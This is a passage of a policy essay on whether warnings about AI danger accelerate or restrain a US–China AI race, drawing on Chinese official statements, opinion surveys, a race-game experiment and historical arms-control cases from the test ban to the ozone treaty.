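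That is close to a paired comparison, which is rare in history. But Guo was choosing words for foreign reporters, and agreeing with a general warning, unlike agreeing to slow down, requires no sacrifice from China. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that the Chinese government has rejected calls to slow AI development because it sees them as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance".

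This is a largely accurate reading of Amodei, who had written that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" to give themselves room to go slowly. A trailing country that accepts a pause on those terms agrees to stay behind. Bauschard adds that a very large American lead might make Beijing think its chance to act is running out. He cites a report suggesting that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American work.

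Chinese suspicion also predates the essay. In *Survey*, a study of students at two elite Beijing universities, Corvino and Li (2024) mention observers who in 2023 saw Western "AI doomerism" as a possible attempt to hold back poorer countries. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that on 30 August 2026 a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said the United States must show that its own AI companies face the same safety and audit rules before serious talks could begin. The account also called on negotiators to separate real security threats from mere competition.

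Beijing issues similar warnings. In March 2026 a Defence Ministry spokesman said that American military use of AI risked "technological runaway" and could one day bring about the world of *The Terminator*, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. He also objected to any country using a lead in AI to seek absolute military dominance. Like Amodei, he warned of a danger to everyone while criticizing a rival, and his warning probably did not slow the Pentagon down.

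Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown may be the wrong way to approach Chinese companies and officials. She would start with shared cybersecurity practices and preventing terrorists from misusing AI. Matt Sheehan suggests that each country reduce the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. The main advantage of his plan is that it requires little trust, but both countries would still develop AI as fast as before.

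### What public texts reveal about Chinese decisions

Journalists learned from leaks how lobbying changed Trump's June 2026 order, but nobody has published a comparable account of a Chinese AI decision. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes the Politburo's study sessions as two-hour meetings and counts Xi's remarks after the 2025 session among his "precious few" direct statements on AI. Even for that session, the fullest public account is a report by Xinhua, the state news agency, according to DigiChina's *Forum* on it. The report shows what the Party wants officials to repeat, but not who disagreed or what the professor who gave the lecture told the Politburo.

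The audience for each warning also matters. Li in Dalian and Xi in Shanghai were addressing foreign guests, and may have wanted to impress them by making China sound responsible. Xi's July warning to Chinese scientists is better evidence of worry, since he had less to gain from it abroad. An essay that the minister of state security published on the same day as Amodei's is also better evidence. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that he listed six risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. A security chief who fears for the regime may want tight control over AI companies, but he may equally want the state to have stronger AI than its enemies.

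Translation also makes the texts harder to interpret. The Associated Press quoted Guo as condemning "fearmongering" on 14 September, while CBS News quoted him as objecting to "narratives of threat". In the first version he accuses Amodei of exaggerating, but in the second he may be objecting only to what Amodei wrote about China.

Public silence is also a poor guide to whether a secret programme exists. Soviet newspapers in 1943 printed nothing about Kurchatov's laboratory, and outsiders learned how small it had been only when the archives opened. A secret Chinese AGI programme might leave as few traces in the press, although it would need many chips and many of the engineers who now work for companies. Chinese companies' behaviour may therefore give an earlier sign than Party documents. If Beijing began to stop them from releasing their strongest models, that would be a good reason to think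 it had come to believe that AI could give a decisive advantage.

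## Surveys and experiments on risk, rivalry and support for racing

Surveys and experiments can address some questions that policy documents leave open, but nearly all participants in the studies below were ordinary citizens, not officials.

### Fear of AI and support for military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) examines who supports military AI. It draws on an Ipsos survey from January 2026 of 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six uses from 1 to 7, where 7 meant completely appropriate. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images of enemy supply routes to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human involvement.

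Respondents also said how far they agreed that AI would cause mass unemployment, that it could take control of people's lives away from them, that it would help parties manipulate voters, and that it could threaten humanity's existence. Before collecting data, Jungherr and his colleagues had publicly registered a prediction that people who saw more risk in AI would be less willing to let armies use it.

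They found the opposite. Each extra point on the risk scale went with 0.10 points more support for military AI, after allowing for country, age, education and several political attitudes. Someone at the top of the risk scale would be about 0.6 points more supportive than someone at the bottom, which is a small difference. The association with belief in AI's benefits was more than four times as strong (0.45 per point), and the association with a general readiness to use military force was also stronger (0.17). But the association with risk was fairly consistent across the nine countries. It was somewhat stronger for the system that kills without human involvement, which people who fear losing control of AI would be expected to like least.

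Jungherr and colleagues suggest two explanations. Some people may worry about AI because they see it as powerful. If they also expect other states to build military AI, they may conclude that their own country needs it too. The critics make the same argument about governments. The other explanation is that people who call AI very risky mostly mean that it is important, and would also call it very beneficial.

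The survey found a correlation, but it measured everything at the same time, so it can't show which of these explanations is right or whether fear of AI came first. Nobody in it received a warning, so it also can't show that a warning would raise support for military AI.

Other results give mixed support to the first explanation, that fear of a rival makes military AI look necessary. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive of military AI. But distrust of China made no clear difference anywhere, even in Taiwan or the United States, where fear of China should be strongest.

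The positive link between perceived risk and support for military AI may also arise because some people give high ratings to almost any statement in a questionnaire. The same habit could explain why confidence in the international order also went with more support, again contrary to the registered prediction.

A month earlier, 14,239 people in seven countries had taken part in an experiment whose results seem to point the other way. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed them pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. People chose a proposal that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than one that put innovation first.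 The preference was about as strong for AI in warfare as for AI in workplaces and policing, and stronger among people who saw AI as risky.

So people who fear AI are more willing to let armies use it and more eager to regulate it. Someone may, without contradiction, want her country's army to have AI because an enemy will have it, and want strict rules for AI because it frightens her. A politician could use her fear to justify either a weapons budget or a safety law.

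None of the proposals in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey let a rival get ahead, though, so respondents didn't have to weigh safety against falling behind. The preference for safety was weakest in India and China, and in China it was not statistically significant. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones and Americans had no clear preference, while respondents in the other five countries preferred international rules. These results weaken the hope that public opinion will push the two leading AI powers towards an agreement.

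### The arms-race messages of 2018

Only one of these surveys gave people different messages about an AI race and compared the effects. The researchers Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran it in 2018 with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then at Oxford. The survey is now dated, since it predates ChatGPT by more than four years. According to GovAI's *Appendix A*, the polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 Americans and selected 2,000 of them to match the adult population.

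Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, and that the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, weapons and propaganda. One group read nothing more. The other three read a short news article, and GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes what each article contained:

- The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
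- The article on the risks of a race warned that it could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The "common humanity" article gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then considered two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the race worse. The second was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some of its advantages.

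On average, people weakly agreed with both policies, and agreement with one was almost unrelated to agreement with the other (correlation −0.05). The articles had little effect, except for Musk's warning, which lowered agreement with military investment by 27%, according to GovAI. People who read it were also more likely to treat the two policies as alternatives.

Neither article warning of catastrophe made people keener to race, which counts against the critics. But Hawking's article made the same claim as Musk's and had no clear effect. Three articles and two statements give six comparisons, which at the usual 5% threshold will produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time. The effect of Musk's warning may be real, but the experiment needs to be repeated.

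The design also left out the most interesting comparison, a group with no rival in mind, because everyone read that a race with China was beginning. That may be why the nationalist article had no additional effect. In another survey that year, cited by GovAI, the Brookings Institution found that support for AI in warfare rose if adversaries were developing it. The two warnings were also about war between countries, not AI escaping its builders' control, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a warning like the CAIS statement.

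Many Americans already found the danger of an AI race plausible. In another part of the survey, Zhang and Dafoe described a race in which both countries deployed military systems that they couldn't fully understand or control. About 44% of respondents who read this thought there was at least a 60% chance that such a race would affect large numbers of Americans within ten years (GovAI, 2019).

### Playing the race for money

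In 2026 Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which tests assumptions from the formal models on human players. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

Each player ran a company in a technology race against one competitor. In every round, both simultaneously chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

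Winners risked a setback that would wipe out their earnings, and the risk rose the more often they had chosen unsafe development. Players who always chose it faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The race lasts nine rounds on average. If both players always play safe, each earns 59 points. If both always play unsafe, the expected score for each works out to 61 points in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, 27 in the 60% group and about 7 in the 90% group.

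In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that the 90% group would play more safely than the 60% group, but it did not.

Even the drop from 64% to 56% is uncertain. The experimenters added the 10% group later, and 67 of its 97 members were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60% group. Once they controlled for nationality and other differences, the level of risk no longer had a statistically significant effect.

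Players have some reason to keep playing unsafe even at the 90% risk level. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe round is enough to win. In a nine-round race, that round carries only a 10% chance of a setback and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99. Each player can see that the other has the same temptation.

The players' general appetite for risk didn't predict how often they played unsafe either. To measure it, the researchers had each player pick one of six gambles before the race, from a sure payment to a coin toss between almost nothing and a large sum.

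The best predictor of unsafe play was the rival's last move. If the rival had just played unsafe, the odds that a player would do so roughly doubled. Players were also more likely to play unsafe when they were behind, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect appeared only when both players had played safe in the previous round, and it was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). Players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival were, if anything, more likely to do so again when they were ahead. The experimenters looked for these patterns only after their registered predictions had failed, so the patterns should be tested on new players.

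If governments behave like these players, warnings that a rival is cutting corners will speed up a race more than warnings about the technology's dangers will slow it down. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests the same. But the experiment leaves out the danger that most AI warnings are about. Reckless players endangered only themselves, whereas a loss of control over AI would also harm the loser of the race. The prize was also the same for everyone, so the experiment can't show how players would act if they were persuaded that it was enormous. And a person who may lose £2 is under far less pressure than a president, both to race and to be careful.

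### Safety against the lead over China

American polls about AI and China seem to contradict each other. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a more cautious path, commissioned a poll whose results TIME published. RAND published *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* in 2025. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reported a poll by Change Research, the firm where he works. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) is the newest of the four.

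| Source | Date and sample | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | June 2024, 1,040 Americans | A careful approach, or moving as fast as possible to be first with "extremely powerful AI" | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred care |
| RAND | Spring 2025, 2,000 adults | How important American leadership in AI is, from 0 to 10 | 72% gave at least 6; 37% gave 10 |
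| Swartz | April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if the lead might go to China | A majority wanted stricter rules |
| Pew Research Center | June 2026, 3,488 adults | How important it is that the United States leads in developing AI | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |

Americans value the lead in AI when pollsters mention no tradeoff, as in the RAND and Pew surveys, but most choose safety when keeping the lead means giving something up. In a March 2025 Change Research survey of 2,299 voters, a majority wanted to keep the American lead and slow down China's AI development, and a majority also wanted stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive.

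Reported support also depends on the scale and on which figure is emphasized. RAND counted every answer from 6 to 10 and reported that a majority considered American leadership crucial. Pew Research Center emphasized the 43% who called it extremely or very important. Adding the 34% who said "somewhat" brings Pew's figure to 77%, close to RAND's 72%, so someone writing a speech about the race could cite any of these numbers for nearly the same opinion.

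The AI Policy Institute's wording favoured its own side. Its careful option included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which a voter who cared only about beating China might also want. On another question, which offered a harder choice, half of the respondents wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI, through safety restrictions and aggressive testing. Only 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over Beijing, even though the wording included the claim that AI could give one country such an advantage. But the more popular option depends on America being ahead and able to make others obey, so support for it isn't support for mutual restraint.

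Many Americans don't believe the United States is ahead in AI. In Pew's poll, 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third weren't sure. The belief is older than the recent warnings. In 2018, GovAI found that 52% of Americans rated Chinese AI research above average or the best in the world, and 46% said the same of American research. If falling behind does make people reckless, as the race game weakly suggests, politicians who want to race have a receptive audience even if they never mention superintelligence.

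In RAND's data, people who said they were more familiar with AI products such as ChatGPT put more weight on American leadership, but they weren't more worried about China taking the lead. RAND concludes that many Americans see AI as an opportunity to seize, and that their concern about China comes from a wider rivalry. If so, much of the public's enthusiasm for the race comes from visible progress in AI and long-standing suspicion of China, and relatively little comes from warnings. But this is another correlation, and people who already wanted America to win may have read more about AI for that reason.

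Views differ by age and party across the polls. Pew found that 56% of people aged 65 and over called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. The figure was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats. Even so, Swartz reports that more Republicans favoured regulating AI than opposed it, including when the question mentioned losing the lead to China.

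### What an experiment on officials would need

None of these researchers tested officials or legislators, and none varied the claim that AI brings great power separately from the claim that it endangers everyone. These two gaps matter most for the critics' argument.

Lundgren and Tallberg compared ordinary respondents with an elite group, whose members had high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs. The elite group also preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly. If officials resemble this group, polls of the general public overstate how cautious governments are. But its members weren't selected for working in defence, so defence officials may hold different views.

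A suitable experiment would give civil servants, military officers and legislators' staff a short briefing on advanced AI. A random half of the briefings would include the claim that the first country to build it could gain a decisive advantage. Independently, a random half would include the claim that it might escape its builders' control, so some people would read both claims, some only one and some neither. Each briefing would also give, at random, one of three intelligence assessments of the main rival: that it was racing, that it was not racing, or that its intentions were unclear. Zhang and Dafoe's design did not vary this assessment.

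Afterwards the officials would divide a fixed budget between making AI more capable, making it safer, and inspecting foreign projects. They would also say whether they would accept a pause that both countries could verify. A fixed budget is better than a scale of agreement because it forces people to choose between goals, whereas on a scale they can agree with everything, as Americans did in 2018.

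If the critics are right, the claim about power should raise spending on capability, and the claim about danger should do little to bring it back down. But Grace's games and the worked example imply that the result depends on how large each official thinks the prize and the risk are, so the experimenters should ask for both estimates. A week later, they should also ask the officials to write down what the briefing said, which would help settle the disagreement between Karnofsky and Grace about what listeners remember.

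The obstacle is recruiting enough officials. Detecting a fairly small effect of one claim (a fifth of a standard deviation) would take about 800 people. Detecting an equally small change in the effect of the claim about power when the claim about danger is added would take about 3,200, and few governments would lend that many officials to a survey. Having each official judge several briefings, as Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents judged several proposals, would reduce the number a good deal. The Chinese half of the experiment would be much harder to arrange, and the race depends on both sides.

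Researchers can ask a language model to play an official thousands of times. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) used seven models as players in the race game. Models that played unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to a rival or to falling behind. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the score. Changing how the models had to write their answers could also change their later moves, even though the game was the same, so such results can't stand in for the judgement of real officials.

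## Historical cases in which warnings led to restraint

No study has yet tested a warning on a sample of officials, but in several historical cases governments gave something up after their officials heard warnings. Five of these cases, from the test ban of 1963 to the ozone treaty of 1987, help to show when a warning leads to restraint. In the case of biological weapons, the United States gave up its programme while the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own.

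### Fallout and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on nearby islanders and on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. Within weeks of the explosion Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a halt to testing. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition for a test ban signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

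Pauling and his allies argued that every test harmed everyone, whoever conducted it. Strontium-90 from the explosions behaves like calcium in the body, so it passed from grass to cows' milk and then into children's bones. Volunteers in St Louis collected baby teeth to measure it, and in 1961 they reported that the amount had risen in children born as testing increased. Nobody doubted the bomb's power by then, so the warning did not change what governments believed about it.

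Some weapons scientists used the warnings about fallout to argue for more testing. In June 1957 Edward Teller and the physicist Ernest Lawrence told President Eisenhower that with more tests they could build "clean" bombs that produced almost no fallout. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union still suspended their tests in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later.

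In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, under water and in space. They could still test underground, and the United States carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it. A complete ban had failed because the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three. France and China didn't sign. France tested in the air until 1974, and China until 1980.

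The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, probably does more than fallout to explain why the Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed in 1963. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, and Kennedy hoped that a ban would hinder the Chinese bomb. When Kennedy presented the treaty on television, he gave fallout as the second of four reasons, after the relaxation of tension. Warnings about fallout may better explain why the treaty banned the tests that spread it, but these were also the tests that governments could detect without inspectors. Public protest faded once testing moved underground, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on adding to their arsenals.

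### The argument put to Nixon

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, spent the summer of 1963 as a consultant to the American government's new arms control agency. He visited Fort Detrick, the army's centre for germ warfare, where a colonel showed him a building for producing anthrax and explained that anthrax would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalls concluding that the United States, more than any other country, should not want a "super cheap strategic weapon" in the world, and that it was in its interest to keep such weapons so expensive that almost nobody else could afford them.

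Six years later Henry Kissinger, a friend of Meselson's, became Richard Nixon's national security adviser and asked Meselson for papers on the subject. In *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925* (Meselson, 1969), Meselson argued that the United States didn't need lethal germs to deter a nuclear attack because its nuclear forces already did that, so it would lose nothing by promising not to use germs first. But germ weapons could give a country without nuclear weapons a way to threaten a large city. They were much simpler and cheaper to make than nuclear weapons, and would remain available even if the new treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded. As far as anyone knew, no such country had yet made them. "Our major interest is to keep other nations from acquiring them," he concluded.

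Meselson thought that the American programme made restraint by other countries harder. In his view, the testing grounds and a large production plant in Arkansas had made those countries unsure of American intentions, and a binding promise would remove much of that doubt. He wrote in *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare* that America's leading position gave its example an important and possibly decisive effect on what others did. A weapons programme can draw other countries' attention to a weapon as effectively as any warning can, an example of Bostrom's attention hazard.

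Meselson was frank about how many people the weapons could kill, and he treated their power as a reason for restraint. Because they were also cheap, he argued, they would help weak states more than strong ones and erode the lead of the strongest country. The weapon Einstein and Frisch had described would instead strengthen whoever built it first. In this paper Meselson asked only that the United States ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the first use of gas and germs in war but not their manufacture.

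On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would give up germ weapons altogether, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He warned publicly that such weapons could start global epidemics and said that humanity already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". According to his speechwriter William Safire, however, he said privately that he would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

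Nixon's officials had reached a similar view through a review of the programmes. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, had asked for it, according to the State Department's list of official papers, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. In October the National Security Council staff summarized the results for their superiors. They wrote that lethal germs were unreliable, hard to control, slow to act and probably redundant in a nuclear war, and therefore had "no clearly defined military utility". They also wrote that keeping a full capability would do unacceptable political harm, with no military gain to offset it. Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, opposed keeping one.

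The official summary includes Meselson's argument that the weapons added little to American strength. It notes that almost any industrial nation could make them, but omits his other argument, that an American programme would encourage others. Kissinger heard that argument from Meselson directly, and some historians think it mattered. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a fear among American planners that hostile poor countries would acquire "a poor man's atomic bomb". Secret American trials had shown that germs could kill on a huge scale, and according to the article, Nixon renounced biological weapons partly to make others believe that they were hardly worth having. If so, he achieved restraint by publicly denying that the weapons were powerful while his own experts believed they were.

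In 1969 Nixon gave up biological weapons, which his officials thought useless, but kept the country's lethal gas and promised only not to use it first. The Soviet Union had gas, and the army wanted to be able to reply in kind. In the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, he ordered officials to stop using the joint term "chemical and biological warfare" and to treat the two programmes separately. Both weapons horrified the public, and he decided on both on the same day with the same advisers, so the different outcomes suggest that military usefulness mattered most to the government. The comparison comes close to isolating a cause, though germs were also harder to control than gas.

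The Vietnam War also influenced the decision. Critics at home and abroad were attacking the United States for using tear gas and herbicides there, and renouncing germ weapons was an easy way to answer them. Nixon's later decision on toxins, the poisons that living things make, reflected the same concern. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them if chemists could make them artificially. Meselson wrote another paper for Kissinger, full of technical points, and added a line from a newspaper editorial asking how the president could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism". Nixon gave up all toxins. Meselson told Statecraft that Kissinger said only the section on the president's authority and credibility had mattered to him.

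Britain had meanwhile proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed it at first but changed its position in 1971, and the superpowers negotiated the final text. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, points out that they dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site inspections. A government that thought the weapons useless had little reason to insist on inspections. The two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

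### The Soviet programme

By Leitenberg's dates, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the country's germ weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet government signed the convention banning such weapons. Writers often date the decision to after the convention. The Soviet Union was in breach of the ban from 1975.

Nobody outside Russia has seen the papers that would explain why. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) relies mainly on scientists from the programme's civilian branch, who had no access to decisions at the top. Leitenberg and Zilinskas had interviewed many of them for a joint history, and nearly all credited one man, the chemist Yuri Ovchinnikov.

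Ovchinnikov was in his mid-thirties, a rising member of both the Academy of Sciences and the Party, and one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo. Western biologists were learning to move genes from one organism to another, while Soviet biology was far behind, partly because Stalin had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up, and Zilinskas thinks he saw that promising military uses was the quickest way to get it. People credit him with saying that the Central Committee would give nothing for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though the remark may be apocryphal.

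In 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov reportedly wrote to the Central Committee that the Soviet Union needed the new methods for biological weapons and that national defence depended on it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first scientist to defect from the programme, never read the memorandum, but friends told him that Ovchinnikov had modelled it on a physicist's letter urging Stalin to build nuclear weapons. Zilinskas dates that letter to 1938, which can't be right, since Hahn and Strassmann split uranium only that December. A likelier model is Flerov's letter of 1942, which had persuaded the Kremlin.

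His ally in the army was General Yefim Smirnov, a doctor who had run the germ weapons directorate since 1954. In the late 1960s Smirnov had to defend it against colleagues in the defence ministry who thought germ weapons were pointless because the country had so many nuclear weapons. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened these critics, since the Americans had given the same reason for it. If he is right, some Soviet officers took in the message that Nixon had intended for weaker states.

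Ovchinnikov and Smirnov could answer them by pointing to the American threat. They probably argued that the Americans were about to use genetic engineering for weapons and had only hidden their programme in companies and universities. An American army journal had published an article in 1970 on the possibility of new biological weapons. In the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have had official approval, so Soviet officers were likely to assume the same of an American one. Soviet military intelligence also tended to exaggerate American strength, which helped generals to win funds. Leonid Brezhnev, the Party leader, disliked thinking about military questions and left most of them to the defence ministry.

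American deception may have encouraged the Soviet programme. The FBI and the army were feeding Moscow false information about chemical and biological weapons, and after November 1969 they used a double agent to claim that a secret American germ programme was continuing. The White House learned of this only in early 1971 and had stopped it by the middle of the year. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history, in which they wrote that the deception "may have led to" a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that, judging by his interviews, the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both statements could be true if Soviet leaders had made that decision for other reasons and the false reports influenced only their choice of weapons. Zilinskas also thinks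 that the most senior Soviet intelligence chiefs must have known that the American programme had ended.

The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, many of them under Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization. But the weapons were less useful than Ovchinnikov had promised. In 1990 the stocks still consisted of ordinary strains, not genetically modified ones, and the delivery systems could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska.

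Soviet leaders also had good evidence that germs endangered their own side. Zilinskas recounts that in 1937 a scientist working on a plague vaccine unknowingly infected himself, travelled to Moscow and infected two other people, and that all three died. The Kremlin responded by moving his institute to an island. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the government blamed tainted meat and continued the programme. Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied it to Western leaders. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, three Russian military laboratories were still closed to foreign inspectors.

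This case fits much of the argument made by critics of AI warnings. Ovchinnikov told the Soviet government that a new technology was powerful and that its rival was about to have it, and the government built weapons. But he wanted this result, as Harteck and Flerov had earlier, and nothing suggests he warned that its own germs could endanger the Soviet Union. The public warnings about germs came from people like Meselson, and the worst one can say of them is that Moscow didn't believe the American response was sincere.

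### Biologists stop their own work

Western biologists became worried about genetic engineering shortly after Soviet leaders had decided to use it. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into a common gut bacterium, but postponed the experiment after a colleague asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter in *Science* asking biologists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until they understood the risks. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume them.

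Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger. Researchers would do the riskier experiments in sealed laboratories, using bacteria too weak to survive outside. The following year the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, made such precautions mandatory for the researchers it funded. It began loosening the rules in 1979 as experiments continued without harm, and by the early 1980s most of the work needed no special permission.

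The warning almost certainly caused the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, because the biologists who gave it were also the ones who stopped. They had other motives too. Many feared that Congress would regulate them if they didn't regulate themselves, and on the last evening of the 1975 Asilomar conference, lawyers told them that they could be liable for accidents. Pausing was also a small sacrifice, since it lasted only about seven months and their competitors were pausing as well. Laboratories depended on the same journals and funders, so a biologist who broke the rules would have had trouble publishing the result.

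The Asilomar organizers left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet biologists attended the meeting while their government was already funding secret work with the same methods. The Asilomar scientists did not prompt that work, since the Soviet decision came more than two years before Berg's letter. Soviet attention to the field also came before any warning. According to Zilinskas, one of Ovchinnikov's colleagues first noticed it through a 1969 paper in *Nature* and the news that Congress was funding genetic research.

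### Nuclear winter and Gorbachev

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested that smoke from fires after a nuclear war would darken the sky. The next year the well-known astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated that the smoke could cool the middle of continents far below freezing for months, an effect they called nuclear winter. Sagan argued that a country that struck first and suffered no retaliation might still starve. He wanted both superpowers to cut their arsenals below the size that could cause a nuclear winter. Two Soviet scientists, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, got similar results with their own model.

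Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard in 2000 that Russian and American models had shown the destruction a nuclear winter would cause, and that this knowledge "was a great stimulus to us" to act. He could have heard of the theory early, because one of his scientific advisers, Yevgeny Velikhov, led a committee of Soviet scientists that studied nuclear winter and promoted the theory abroad.

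In December 1987 Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan agreed to destroy all their ground-based intermediate-range missiles, and in 1991 Gorbachev and George Bush agreed to cut long-range weapons. It is hard to credit much of this to warnings about nuclear winter. The Soviet economy was failing, the arsenal was expensive, and the Chernobyl reactor fire in April 1986 had shown Gorbachev what even a small nuclear disaster involved. He was also recalling his motives long after the event, in an interview where saying he had listened to scientists made him look good. And his concern for what scientists said about shared dangers didn't lead him to close the germ weapons programme, although he had the power to do so.

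In Washington, the Reagan administration used the same warning to support its existing policy. In March 1985 Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, reported to Congress that a nuclear winter was possible but uncertain, and took this as further reason for strong deterrence and for Reagan's planned missile shield. Other scientists soon found a milder effect than Sagan had, and its size is still disputed. At most, nuclear winter gave a leader who already wanted to disarm another reason to do so.

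### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. This would probably cause more skin cancer and damage crops, no matter where people released the gas. American consumers began to avoid spray cans, and the United States banned most of them in 1978. Progress then slowed until 1985, when British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring.

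In September 1987, in Montreal, 24 countries and the European Community agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, before scientists had shown that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. In 1990 they strengthened the treaty to ban CFCs completely, and rich countries set up a fund to help poorer ones stop using them. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty.

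The warning explains this outcome far better than warnings explain any arms treaty, since without it nobody would have had a reason to stop using CFCs, which were cheap, stable and harmless to touch. But the prospect of substitutes made the decision much easier. DuPont, the largest producer, had fought regulation for a decade. In 1986 it announced that it would accept international limits and could have substitutes ready in about five years if rules created a market for them. A strict treaty could even help a company that was ahead on substitutes. American officials also calculated that the United States would gain more from fewer cancers than it would spend, even if it acted alone.

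Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled that some Europeans thought the Americans were using an ozone scare to help their chemical industry, which they suspected of having substitutes ready. The *Global Times* later drew the same suspicious conclusion about Amodei. The Europeans' suspicion delayed an agreement but didn't prevent it, because Europe could make substitutes too and its own scientists had found the ozone hole.

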